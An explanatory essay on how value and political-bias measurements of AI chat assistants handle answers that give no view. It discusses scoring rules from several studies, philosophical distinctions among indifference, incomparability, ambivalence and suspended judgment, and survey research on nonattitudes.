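# Abstention and Neutrality in Measuring the Values of AI Models

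## What can a model mean when it gives no view?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Researchers ask these assistants moral and political questions, often taken from opinion polls or psychological tests, and turn the answers into scores for how far to the left a model leans, which values it puts first, and which groups of people it sounds like. Developers who promise an even-handed product need such scores, and so do outsiders who want to check that promise.

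A no-view answer is any reply that gives no verdict on the question asked, whatever the reason. The assistant may say that it depends, lay out both sides and stop, or decline to answer. Many answers are of this kind. Whoever computes the score has to decide how to treat them, and that choice can change the result a good deal.

"Should abortion be legal?" makes a good test case. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, put almost these words to six assistants. With a user who had given no hint of their own politics, four of the six never took a position, xAI's Grok 4.3 took one in 2 percent of its answers, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly always did. Here are six short replies to the question, all invented:

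- "I think a compromise is right: legal early in pregnancy, restricted later."
- "It depends on the stage of the pregnancy and the reasons."
- "I don't know."
- "Supporters point to a woman's control over her own body. Opponents hold that the fetus has a right to life."
- "I have a view on this, but I'd rather not share it."
- "I can't help with that."

The compromise takes a position, and people who want a total ban will disagree with it, as will people who want no limits. It is called a neutral position, meaning a middle or balanced answer put forward as the right one. A reader still doesn't learn where "early" ends or how firmly the model would stand by the compromise. Strictly speaking, this reply isn't a no-view answer, but it is on the list because scoring rules often give it the same number as replies that take no position.

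"It depends" implies that some circumstance would change the answer. The model may have a complete position, such as that abortion should be legal until a certain week and then only for medical reasons, but have left out the details. The reply may also be a polite way to avoid the subject. A follow-up question that specifies the stage of pregnancy and the reasons for the abortion would often show which it is, but many questionnaires move straight to the next item.

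"I don't know" may be the hardest of the six to take at face value. The model may have weighed the question and remained undecided, which could mean several things, including indifference or suspended judgment. The prompt may also have produced the phrase. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that merely adding an extra answer option can make models deny that they can answer problems they are able to solve. The correct answer still appeared in their written reasoning and in the middle layers of the network. Because those problems have correct answers and abortion law has no agreed one, the finding is only a warning that prompts might have a similar effect on questions about values.

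The description of both sides may be accurate and useful, but it doesn't answer the question. The model may reply this way because its developer wants it to. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, asks Claude to err toward balanced information on political questions and to "generally avoid offering unsolicited political opinions", as most professionals who deal with the public do. A pharmacist who won't discuss abortion with customers may well have an opinion on it. The word "unsolicited" leaves some room, since a person who asks whether abortion should be legal has solicited an opinion. The document also lists balanced perspectives among the defaults that a business building on Claude can switch off, for instance for debate practice. The both-sides reply therefore shows how the product behaves in this setting, but reveals very little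 about what the model would write in another.

The answer "I'd rather not share it" at least implies that the model has a view, without revealing its direction. But people often use that sentence, so a model can reproduce it whether or not anything in the model corresponds to a view.

"I can't help with that" is the least informative reply. Its cause may lie outside the model. Timoneda points out that an assistant consists of a model plus whatever the developer adds to it: standing instructions, classifiers that block some requests before they reach the model, and filters that change an answer before it reaches the user. An outsider usually can't tell which of these produced the reply.

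Abstention means giving no verdict, whether or not the model has one. Every reply listed above except the compromise is an abstention. Refusal is the narrower case in which the model declines the request itself, as in "I can't help with that". The reply in which the model keeps its view private is a borderline case of refusal, because the model acknowledges the topic but declines to give what the user asked for.

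The literature doesn't use terms such as "abstention" and "refusal" consistently. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts a definition of abstention as "the refusal to answer a query", which treats abstention and refusal as the same thing. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models hold back on questions they cannot properly answer, has its judge model treat "I don't know", "I am not sure" and "I can't say" alike. This is reasonable for factual questions, because a model that gives any of these responses avoids making up an answer. But on a topic like abortion, it hides the difference between having no opinion and not sharing one.

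Timoneda broadens "refusal" in a different way. An answer counts as a refusal if the assistant declines to give a view of its own, even if it describes the sides without endorsing any. Timoneda argues that setting out both cases and withholding judgment doesn't show that an assistant is a centrist, which seems right. The distinction is a fine one, however. "I think both sides have real merit" counts as taking a position because the assistant presents it as its own view, though it gives the reader no idea what the law should be. Two judge models classified and scored every answer, and they agreed in 93.9 percent of cases. A human coder's annotations of 700 answers matched theirs less closely, with a correlation of 0.74.

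*Clash of Languages* (2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by grading each response twice, once for how far the assistant complied with the request and once for how much it hedged. An essay full of caveats therefore gets different scores from a flat refusal.

### Three ways of asking

How much of this variety the researcher sees depends on the format of the question. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates structured tests, which fix the possible responses in advance, from open-ended conversations and from simulations in which the model plays a role. Structured tests are easy to run and score, while free answers are closer to ordinary use but harder to standardise. Apart from simulations, most value measurements use a rating scale, a choice between two options, or an open question.

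On a rating scale, the model picks from an ordered list, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and each option has a number. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built an early and influential version from 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. They numbered the options 1, 2, 3 and so on. Pew prints options like "neither good nor bad" last, which is out of order, so they gave such options the average of the other options' numbers. If "very good" is 1 and "very bad" is 2, "neither" is 1.5. They gave "Refused" no number. They hold that any response, including a refusal, encodes an opinion, but they saw no clear place for refusals on the scale and compared refusal rates separately.

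The rule for "neither" would also apply to "it depends" and "not sure". One Pew item, on whether private citizens should be allowed to fly drones in certain places, includes "it depends" next to "should" and "should not". Another, on the use of makeup to darken the skin for a Halloween costume, includes "not sure" after four grades of acceptability. Both options come just before "refused" and outside the order of the list, so under the same rule they would be scored as the average too, and a conditional answer and an admission of ignorance would both count as the centre.

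Such a list of lettered answers has no option for describing both sides. Santurkar and colleagues took the probability that the model gave to each answer letter as the next piece of text, ignored every other continuation, and rescaled the letter probabilities to add up to one. They also checked how much probability the letters had received before rescaling, and found at least 30 percent on average. For some of those models, all far less capable than today's, much of the probability may therefore have gone to text that the score left out. Other researchers let the model write a reply and classify it afterwards. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) maps free text onto the scale's categories where possible and counts each model's refusals.

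Paired choice is more restrictive. The researcher describes two outcomes and asks which one the model prefers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), the prompt ends with "Please respond with only 'A' or 'B'." This is a forced choice, a format that allows only substantive answers. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) also forbids the model to offer a compromise or to claim that both values matter. Under instructions like these, a model that obeys has to replace each of the six replies about abortion with a letter.

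The letters become numbers in steps. *Utility Engineering* repeats each question, with the two outcomes in both orders, and counts how often each one wins. It then assumes that the value a model places on an outcome varies a little from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that outcome x beats outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

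where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices, and the means serve as the model's utilities. If x and y each win half the time, the formula gives them equal means, because Φ(0) is one half.

Some replies that amount to "no view" still look like choices under this procedure. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "A" whichever outcome was labeled A. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car. *Utility Engineering* interprets the constant "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference. Averaging over the two orders turns it into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict held-out choices better. This is decent evidence that 50–50 summarizes those pairs well, but weaker evidence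 of indifference, because a model that found the two outcomes impossible to compare, or had no settled answer, could also answer "A" every time.

Conversely, a model may have no settled preference but pick an outcome anyway. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) objects that forced choice records a decisive answer and one forced from an undecided state in the same way, although the two may not deserve the same moral weight. Letting the model decline doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds the options "Equal Preference" and "Depends", but has to leave those answers out to build its rankings. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) scores a value by the number of times the model prefers it to a rival, divided by the number of dilemmas in which the two meet. Suppose honesty and loyalty meet in ten dilemmas, and the model chooses honesty in five,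 loyalty in two, and neither in three. Taken literally, the formula gives honesty 0.5, which looks like no preference, even though the model chose honesty in five of the seven dilemmas it decided.

An open question lets the model answer in free text, which a second model, the judge, then labels. The text preserves the differences among all six replies, but whether the labels do depends on the judge's instructions. Timoneda has the judges first decide whether the answer takes a position, then place it between 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) and 10 (legal in all cases). Refusals get no score in the main analysis.

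Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, asked six models for essays, speeches, letters and other texts on 107 Swedish policy proposals. Their judge labels each text on a scale from "only pro" (+2) to "only con" (−2), or as a refusal, which gets no score. The middle label, worth 0, covers text that is descriptive, unclear or roughly balanced. A description of both sides therefore scores zero in the Swedish study but gets no score in the abortion study. Each rule suits its task, since a balanced essay fulfils a request for an essay, while a balanced summary doesn't answer "should it be legal?" The difference also helps explain why Bruinsma and colleagues found refusals in 0.9 percent of texts, while five of Timoneda's six assistants refused between 76 and 100 percent of the time on abortion.

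Here is roughly how the six replies would fare under the published rules. Some cells are a matter of interpretation.

| Reply | Rating scale, Santurkar and colleagues | Open answer, Timoneda | Open answer, Bruinsma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compromise is right | the number of the option it picks, often the middle | a score near 5 | 0 |
| It depends | average of the other options, if on the list | up to the judge | probably 0 |
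| I don't know | average of the other options, if on the list | no score, a refusal | 0 or a refusal |
| Both sides, no verdict | no matching option | no score, a refusal | 0 |
| Has a view, won't share it | "refused", no score | no score, a refusal | no score, a refusal |
| I can't help with that | "refused", no score | no score, a refusal | no score, a refusal |

Some researchers ask again when a model gives no view. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) resubmits certain prompts up to five more times after a refusal or an unreadable answer, and excludes a prompt only if all six attempts fail. If a model refuses four times out of five, and the attempts are independent, six attempts will produce at least one answer about 74 percent of the time, so the data will show a model that usually refuses as one that usually answers. The paper also reports refusal rates from before the reruns, so readers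 can see how much the reruns changed.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores answers to open questions for bias from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Its grader checks for five faults, including presenting a political opinion as the model's own and declining to engage with a political question without a valid reason. A compromise offered as the model's own view and a reply of "I can't help with that" would both raise the score, while a fair description of both sides would largely satisfy the rubric. A low score is not evidence that the model is moderate, because the test penalises stating any position, including a moderate one.

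### Ten questions

Suppose a model gets ten statements. Agreeing scores +1, disagreeing scores −1, and the midpoint of the scale is 0. The model agrees with three, disagrees with one and gives no view on six. The scores for its four verdicts add up to 2.

In one example, a model gives a verdict on four of ten questions, with scores that add up to 2, and gives no view on the other six. A researcher who codes "no view" as the midpoint, 0, divides 2 by ten and reports a mean of 0.2. A second researcher drops the six answers, divides by four and reports a mean of 0.5. A third reports the six separately by writing "0.5 at 40 percent coverage", where coverage is the share of questions on which the model gave a verdict.

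With a score of 0.2, the model looks moderate. With a score of 0.5, it looks opinionated, since it sides with the statement three times out of four. If the headline figure is the 40 percent, it looks evasive. A company or a critic could choose whichever description suited them without misreporting any answers.

When the midpoint is zero, the midpoint-coded mean equals the mean of the verdicts multiplied by coverage, here 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Midpoint coding therefore pulls a model's score toward the centre in proportion to how often the model abstains. A model that agrees with one statement and gives no view on the other nine scores 0.1, which is almost neutral, even though its only verdict was at the extreme of the scale. Dropping the nine abstentions gives 1.0, which is hardly better because it describes the whole model by a single answer.

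Nobody can recover a model's answers from its mean, either. A model that answers all ten questions, agreeing with six statements and disagreeing with four, also scores 0.2. Timoneda describes three assistants that could all average 5 on the abortion scale: one refuses everybody and has its refusals scored at the midpoint, one always gives a balanced answer, and one tells liberal users that abortion should be legal and conservative users that it shouldn't. In the actual data, scoring refusals at 5 made every system except GPT-5.5 look balanced. Coverage would identify the assistant that refuses everybody, but a researcher would have to compare individual answers user by user to tell the balanced assistant from the one that agrees with whoever is asking.

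Coverage also depends on which answers researchers count as verdicts. If two of the six earlier answers without a view turn out, on a closer reading, to be neutral positions like the compromise on abortion, then zero is their correct score, and the result becomes 2 divided by 6, or about 0.33 at 60 percent coverage. If the other four describe both sides, they are also zeros under the rule that Bruinsma and colleagues used for their Swedish texts, and the result returns to 0.2, now with full coverage.

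## How do indifference, ambivalence, incomparability and suspended judgment differ?

Suppose a woman is offered jobs as a corporate lawyer and as a philosopher, and says she can't choose between them. She may think the jobs are equally good, which is indifference. She may think that neither is better but that they aren't equally good, which is incomparability. She may have strong reasons both for and against taking the law job, which is ambivalence. Or she may have thought about which job is better and left the question open, which is suspended judgment. On a scale from "law is much better" to "philosophy is much better", she would probably mark the middle in all four cases.

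She can also be in several of these states at once, because they concern different things. Indifference and incomparability are judgments about how two options compare. Ambivalence concerns how strong the considerations for and against something are, and it doesn't rule out a verdict, so a juror can feel torn and still vote to convict. Suspended judgment is a stance on a question, which may be whether the two jobs are equally good. A single follow-up question therefore won't be enough to tell which of these states an answer reflects.

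### Equally good, or incomparable?

The usual way to tell indifference from incomparability is to make one option slightly better and ask again. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa introduced the argument behind this test, and Joseph Raz later used it to defend incomparability. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls it the small-improvement argument and sets it out like this, with A+ standing for a slightly improved A:

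1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either.

The conclusion follows because anything better than A must also be better than whatever is exactly as good as A. If the two jobs were equally good, the law job with an extra $1,000 in salary would have to be better than the philosophy job. But an extra $1,000 wouldn't settle the choice for most people who can't decide between the two jobs, and if it doesn't, the jobs were not equally good.

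Premise 2 is easy to overlook when the argument is used as a test. If the woman doesn't care about $1,000, her failure to switch isn't evidence either way, so she should also say whether she prefers the better-paid law job to the original one.

A more serious worry is that she may not know which job is better. Someone who suspects that one career is far better, but can't tell which, will be just as unsure after a small raise. If so, premises 1 and 3 are only reports of uncertainty. Chang answers with an example in which you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. It's hard to see what you could be ignorant of in this case, since you are the authority on what tastes better to you.

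That seems right about drinks, but few people would claim the same authority about which of two careers, or two laws, is better. For such cases Chang imagines an appointments committee that has read everything two philosophers have written, argued it through, and concluded that neither has shown more talent. The members think they have positive evidence for that conclusion, and anyone who insists that they are merely ignorant has to explain why careful people keep making the same mistake. This shifts the burden of proof somewhat, but in a particular case the person answering may still not know which option is better, especially after only ten seconds of thought.

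### Parity and vagueness

Raz took the argument to show that some options can't be compared. Chang accepts that "better", "worse" and "equally good" can all fail to apply, but thinks the options may still be comparable through a fourth relation, which Chang calls parity.

One argument for parity starts by supposing that Mozart and Michelangelo are not equally creative, but that neither is more creative than the other. Suppose also that there is a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly worse than the last in one respect, ending with a very bad sculptor named Talentlessi. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is plainly more creative. If a small change in a single respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable, then Mozart is also comparable with each sculptor back up the series, including Michelangelo. Mozart and Michelangelo are therefore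 on a par.

This argument looks a lot like the old puzzle that if removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap, a single grain must still be a heap. Chang denies that the argument has the same flaw. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson, 2014) argues that Chang's defence misses one way the argument could have it, and that this would also explain why the small-change premise sounds so plausible.

John Broome thinks vagueness explains the hard cases. A man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and in the same way it may be indeterminate whether the law job is better than the philosophy job. Broome argues for this using what he calls the collapsing principle. Gustafsson (2018) states the principle in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?* as follows: if it is false that y is more F than x, and not false that x is more F than y, then it is true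 that x is more F than y. Roughly, if only one of two things has any claim to be more F than the other, then it is more F.

Suppose the philosophy job stays fixed while the lawyer's salary varies from miserable to enormous. Philosophy is better at the lowest salaries and law at the highest. Suppose also that the jobs are incomparable in a zone between them, where it is plainly false that either is better. The upper edge of this zone is surely blurry, so at some salaries it will be false that philosophy is better but unclear whether law is. By the collapsing principle, law is then better at those salaries, so a zone of incomparability would need sharp edges. Broome finds sharp edges incredible, so he rejects the zone and holds that it is vague which job is better throughout the middle range.

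Most of the criticism targets the collapsing principle. Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, argues that the principle yields a contradiction when combined with any borderline case, which makes it "either false or empty". Gustafsson disputes the contradiction but still finds the principle implausible. Herlitz and Andersson (2018), in *A more plausible collapsing principle*, propose a weaker version to avoid the usual counterexamples. The vagueness view doesn't depend on the principle, however. Elson defends the view without it in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, arguing that vagueness can explain most of what is puzzling about such comparisons.

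Interpreting an answer doesn't require resolving this dispute. If the small improvement settles the choice, indifference is a good explanation. If it doesn't, the options may be incomparable, on a par, vaguely ranked, or ranked in a way the person doesn't know. The test can't distinguish these possibilities, but in each case it would be a mistake to record that the person judged the options equal.

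### What choices can reveal

In economics, standard utility theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a parallel theory without this assumption. He thought that completeness was inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept even as a standard of rationality.

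Preferences can be incomplete without being confused. In an invented example, someone rates jobs from 0 to 10 for pay and for interest, and prefers one job to another only if it scores at least as well on both and better on one. Law gets 8 for pay and 4 for interest, and philosophy gets 3 and 9, so this person prefers neither. A raise then lifts the law job's pay score to 8.1. The person now prefers it to the old law job but still not to philosophy, as in the small-improvement argument.

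Replacing each pair of ratings with a single number would invent a preference the person doesn't have. If law and philosophy get different numbers, one outranks the other. If they get the same number, the improved law job must get a higher one, so it outranks philosophy. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* argues more generally that when two items are neither equal nor ranked, no assignment of one number to each can represent how they compare.

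Choices alone don't reveal gaps in a person's preferences. Danan notes in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that if preferences are complete, an observer can infer them from choices, because a person who chooses x over y must like x at least as much as y. If preferences are incomplete, this inference fails, because a person may have to choose between options they haven't ranked, even as equal.

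Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, show that several choices together can reveal more than any single choice. Suppose the woman marks every job she would be content to take. Offered law and philosophy, she marks both. When the better-paid law job is added, she marks that job and philosophy, but not the original law job. If she were indifferent between law and philosophy, she would mark only the better-paid law job, since it would beat both of the others.

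Her pattern breaks a standard rule of choice theory, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. If she was content with law when philosophy was available, the rule requires her to be content with law whenever both are available and she is content with philosophy. Eliaz and Ok build a theory of choice on a weaker version of the rule, so a pattern like hers, which would count as an error under the standard theory, can be a sign of indecisiveness. "Indecisiveness" here covers any missing preference, whether it comes from incomparability or ignorance.

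Gerasimou (2021), in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, tested the idea in an experiment in which 282 people chose bundles of gift cards from menus. They could take several bundles from the same menu, and Gerasimou compared a treatment in which they had to choose with one in which they could take none. Taking two bundles is a natural way to express indifference, and taking none is a natural way to express indecision. A format that demands exactly one bundle doesn't allow either response. A single response is still ambiguous, because people may take two bundles because they can't decide.

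### Weak feelings, or strong ones on both sides?

Attitude researchers found a different ambiguity, in how people feel about a single object. Thurstone's *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928) describes a line running from the people most in favour of something to those most against it, with a "neutral zone representing indifferent attitudes" between them. "Indifferent" here means having little feeling either way. Someone with little feeling about a new law, for example, would normally also be indifferent in the sense of finding it equally good whether the law passes or fails. But a person with powerful reasons on both sides may land in the same zone. *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence* (Priester and Petty, 1996) gives the example of Hamlet, who both longs for death and fears it. A "neutral" rating would miss nearly all of what he feels.

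In 1972 the psychologist Kalman Kaplan proposed splitting the scale in two so that people rate their liking and disliking separately. Riketta (2000), in *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence*, used questions of this kind. Students considered only their positive beliefs and feelings about a person and rated how positive they were from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("very"), then did the same for the negative side. The positive rating minus the negative one correlated at 0.82 with an ordinary scale from likeable to disagreeable, so a single scale of that kind measures roughly the difference between the two sides, but not how strong each side is.

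Call the positive rating P and the negative rating N. Kaplan measured ambivalence as total feeling minus the gap between the two sides, (P + N) − |P − N|, which comes to twice the smaller rating. By this formula a person with ratings of 6 and 3 is exactly as ambivalent as one with 3 and 3, which seems wrong, since the first leans clearly one way. Thompson, Zanna and Griffin proposed another formula, which researchers call the Griffin index:

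ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The first term is the average strength of the two sides, and the second is a penalty for the gap between them, so ambivalence is high when both sides are strong and about equal. The index is 1 − 0 = 1 when P = N = 1, and 5 − 0 = 5 when P = N = 5. On Riketta's scale, the first person has no feelings about the matter and the second has strong feelings in both directions. A single scale would put both people at its midpoint, because P − N is zero in each case.

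The index can also give different attitudes the same score. Someone with P = 4 and N = 2 mildly favours the thing but gets 3 − 2 = 1, the same as the person with no feelings. Reporting the two ratings as well as the index is safer.

The Griffin index partly tracks whether people feel torn. Riketta gave 100 students four adjectives describing an imaginary fellow student, ranging from all positive to all negative. The index was highest for the even mix of two and two and lowest when every adjective was positive, and the mix of adjectives accounted for about 17 percent of the variation in the index. The index correlated at 0.62 with the students' own reports of mixed feelings, the highest of the six formulas Riketta compared. An earlier study by Thompson, Zanna and Griffin had found a correlation of only 0.40. Both correlations are respectable but leave plenty of room for other sources of mixed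 feelings. For example, Priester and Petty suggest that a person who knows a single good thing about something may feel ambivalent because they suspect there are bad things they haven't heard about.

Another problem arises when nearly everyone likes the object more than they dislike it, because the Griffin index then reduces to (3N − P)/2 and rises mainly with the negative rating. A study might then attribute unhappiness to ambivalence when negative feelings alone would explain it. *Ambivalence versus Valence* recommends entering the positive and negative ratings into the analysis separately, which gave more revealing results in its American and Chinese samples.

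A person can also be both ambivalent and indifferent, if they have strong reasons on both sides and judge them exactly equal. High ratings for both sides would show the ambivalence, and a small improvement to one option that tips the choice would show the indifference.

### Leaving the question open

A person who thinks two jobs are incomparable has concluded that neither is better, while a person who has suspended judgment hasn't reached a conclusion about which is better. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, gives the example of someone who thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether Rick is tall. That person won't believe that he is tall or that he isn't, but they aren't agnostic about it. So a useful follow-up is to ask whether there is a right answer that the person doesn't know. The question would have to be about whether an answer exists, not whether anyone could find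 it, because people can be agnostic about things nobody will ever discover.

Suspended judgment also differs from having no belief. You had presumably never wondered whether Charles de Gaulle took a walk along the Seine on July 24, 1967. You had no belief either way, but you hadn't suspended judgment. (If an interviewer had pressed you for an answer, you might have produced a nonattitude, an answer with no settled opinion behind it.)

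Considering a question without forming a belief about the answer is also not enough to suspend judgment. Friedman describes a man who starts to consider whether Friedman's mother once sat on a jury, is interrupted by a phone call, and forgets the question. He has no belief about the answer, but he stopped thinking about the question rather than suspending judgment on it. Deliberate avoidance doesn't count either. Someone so afraid of spiders that they refuse to form any belief about how well spiders see is avoiding the subject and has no stance on it.

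Friedman concludes that suspended judgment must be a distinct attitude that expresses indecision about the answer. An agnostic about God, for example, has a roughly neutral opinion. Raleigh, in *Suspending is Believing*, agrees that suspending judgment is more than lacking a belief, but sees no need for a special attitude. He takes it to be, roughly, the belief that one can't yet tell what the answer is from one's evidence. McGrath, in *Being neutral*, distinguishes three ways to be neutral (agnosticism, inquiry and suspension of judgment) and counts only agnosticism as a genuine attitude toward the truth of the matter. Raleigh's account is the easiest to turn into a question, since an interviewer can ask whether the person can tell the answer from what they know.

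Friedman argues, as Raleigh reports, that suspending judgment on a claim is different from being about 50 percent confident in it. Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence and express it as a number from 0 to 1. Suppose you suspend judgment on each of ten unrelated claims. You may reasonably suspend judgment on whether all ten are true as well. But if your credence in each is 0.5, your credence that all ten are true should be 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.001. Similarly, you can think a lottery ticket is very unlikely to win and still leave open whether it will.

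One way out is to count every credence strictly between 0 and 1 as suspended judgment. Friedman also argues against this. A table could have any of uncountably many exact lengths, and since probabilities can't add up to more than 1, most of those lengths must get a credence of 0. Yet with no evidence about the table, you may surely suspend judgment on whether it is exactly 2 metres long. Del Rio (2022), in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1*, replies that the lack of evidence never forces a credence of 0 on that particular length, only on some lengths or other. If your other attitudes do commit you to a credence of 0 for 2 metres, you are as certain as you can be that the table isn't that long, and it would be odd to suspend judgment. The reply seems to work against this argument, but del Rio still agrees with Friedman that no precise credence, or range of them, is a plausible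 account of suspended judgment, and argues elsewhere that identifying it with credences has serious drawbacks.

Asking for odds helps to distinguish suspended judgment from a credence of 0.5. A person with a credence of 0.5 can say "fifty-fifty" and should regard an even bet on either side as fair. A person who has suspended judgment may have no number to offer, or may offer one far from 50 percent.

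### Using the tests on a language model

A researcher can put the same tests to a language model as follow-up questions. In *Utility Engineering*, for example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car. The researcher could next offer $3,100 against the car, in both orders. If GPT-4o takes the money both times, its earlier answers can reasonably be read as indifference. If it still answers "A" both times, the two outcomes may be incomparable for it, or it may just tend to pick the first letter. A choice between $3,100 and $3,000 would help to tell which. The other sums mentioned earlier are too far from $3,000 to serve as small improvements.

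| State | Test | What a single midpoint score loses |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Improve one option slightly, and it wins | Little, since the options really are tied |
| Incomparability, including parity | Improve one option slightly, and it still doesn't win; the person denies that there is a hidden right answer | The options are not tied, and a better version of one may still not beat the other |
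| Ambivalence | Ask for positive and negative ratings separately, and both are high | The strength of each side |
| Suspended judgment | The person has considered the question, thinks it has an answer, and can't tell what it is | The answer may turn out to lie far from the middle |
| A credence of 50 percent | Ask for odds, and the person gives even ones | The number is a degree of confidence, not a moderate position |
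| Question never considered | Ask whether the person had thought about it before, and they hadn't | There was no view to score |

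## What happens when people are offered a "don't know" option?

Survey researchers dealt with no-view answers long before anyone polled a language model. They worried at least as much about the opposite problem, that people will take a side on a question they have never thought about. Such an answer is called a nonattitude, and it is recorded the same way as a firm opinion. The obvious remedy is a don't-know filter, a question or option that lets people say they have no opinion before or instead of answering. Filters reduce the number of people who take a side, often by about a fifth. Researchers still disagree about whether the people who choose "don't know" had no opinion, or had one and didn't bother to work it out.

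### Thirteen people out of twenty

The idea of nonattitudes comes mostly from a panel study that interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Philip Converse (1964) compared their answers across interviews. On a typical policy question, only about 13 out of 20 people took the same side twice in a row, when ten would be expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Converse guessed that about 18 out of 20 members of Congress would do so, but he had no panel of politicians to check this.

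Two findings count against the explanation that people changed their minds. Smith (1981) points out in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the debate, that the overall totals barely moved, so many changes in one direction would have had to cancel out about as many in the other. Also, if opinions had drifted, people's answers should agree less after four years than after two, but Converse found that people's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 just as well as their answers in 1958 did.

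He proposed a "black and white" model, in which some people have a fixed opinion and never change it, and everyone else answers at random. The model is crude, but it makes a prediction that could easily have failed. In an invented panel of 1,000 people, suppose 300 have fixed opinions and 700 toss a coin at every interview. About 350 of the coin-tossers will change sides between the first and second interviews. The other 650 people will give the same answer twice, 350 of them by luck. At the third interview, the 350 who switched should split evenly, whatever they said at the second, because only coin-tossers ever switch. The other 650 should be much steadier, because they include everyone with a fixed opinion.

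Converse tried this on the statement that government should leave "things like electric power and housing" to private businessmen. The model predicted that answers at the second and third interviews would correlate at 0 among the switchers and at 0.47 among the rest. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49. By Converse's count, fewer than 20 percent of the electorate had a real opinion on the matter.

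The model fits one question remarkably well. Converse had picked that question as the most likely to suit the model, because it was abstract and little had happened in those years to change anyone's mind about it. The other questions fit less well. To explain them, he had to add a small group of people who really had changed their minds, and with that group included, the model no longer makes an exact prediction.

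Ambivalence could produce the same pattern, since someone with equally strong reasons on both sides might also answer one way in 1956 and the other way in 1958. Converse considers this explanation in a footnote and calls it "patently absurd" for the question on power and housing, because it would require some people to be completely certain and everyone else to be perfectly balanced. That seems right for electric power, but the argument would be weaker for abortion, where it's easy to believe that many people are torn.

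### Vague questions and mixed feelings

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed the questions. A person may have a stable attitude that a vague question catches badly, so that the answer is the attitude plus some error. In the simplest version, attitudes never change and the errors in different interviews are unrelated. The correlation between two interviews is then

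r = variance of attitudes / (variance of attitudes + variance of errors).

Time doesn't appear in this formula, so answers four years apart should agree as well as answers two years apart, which is what Converse found. For the question on power and housing, the correlation between 1956 and 1958 was 0.24. On this reading, attitudes account for 24 percent of the variation in the answers and error for the rest. The question leaves room for error because someone who wants private power stations and public housing has a clear position on both but no good way to answer.

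Achen attributes nearly all of the inconsistency to "the vagueness of the questions" rather than to "any failure by the respondents". The formula can't establish this, because it gives the same result whatever causes the errors. If the unstable answers are nonattitudes, they should come mainly from people who know and care little about politics. Achen and another political scientist, Robert Erikson, looked for this pattern in the same panel and found no relation between the stability of people's answers and their education, political interest or political knowledge. Smith repeated the analysis and came to essentially the same conclusion.

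This counts against Converse's view but may not refute it, because he also thought that people specialise. Someone who follows racial policy may ignore foreign aid, so a general measure of interest in politics may miss how interested they are in a particular issue. Smith cites telephone panels in which the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked respondents how important each issue was to them. People who thought an issue was important gave steadier answers about it.

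Erikson tested whether switchers' answers to one question correlated with their answers to others, which random answers shouldn't do. They did, about half as strongly as those of steady respondents (0.29 against 0.60), and he rejected the literal version of the black-and-white model. But his average covered all eight issues, including those on which Converse had allowed for real changes of mind. Smith compared answers on power and housing with answers on the other domestic issues and found a steeper drop, from above 0.4 among steady respondents to around 0.1 among switchers. So Converse was probably close to the truth about the power and housing question. For most other questions, Smith's continuum from no attitude, through loose and changeable ones, to settled opinions is more believable.

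Zaller and Feldman (1992) question whether a person's answers must reflect a single true attitude. In their account, most people hold both favourable and unfavourable considerations about an issue, and answer from whichever ones come to mind. A woman who has just talked to a friend who had an abortion may answer a question about abortion one way, and then the other way a month later, after a sermon. Neither answer would be random or mistaken. Part of the evidence comes from interviews, repeated about a month later, in which people described what was on their minds as they answered.

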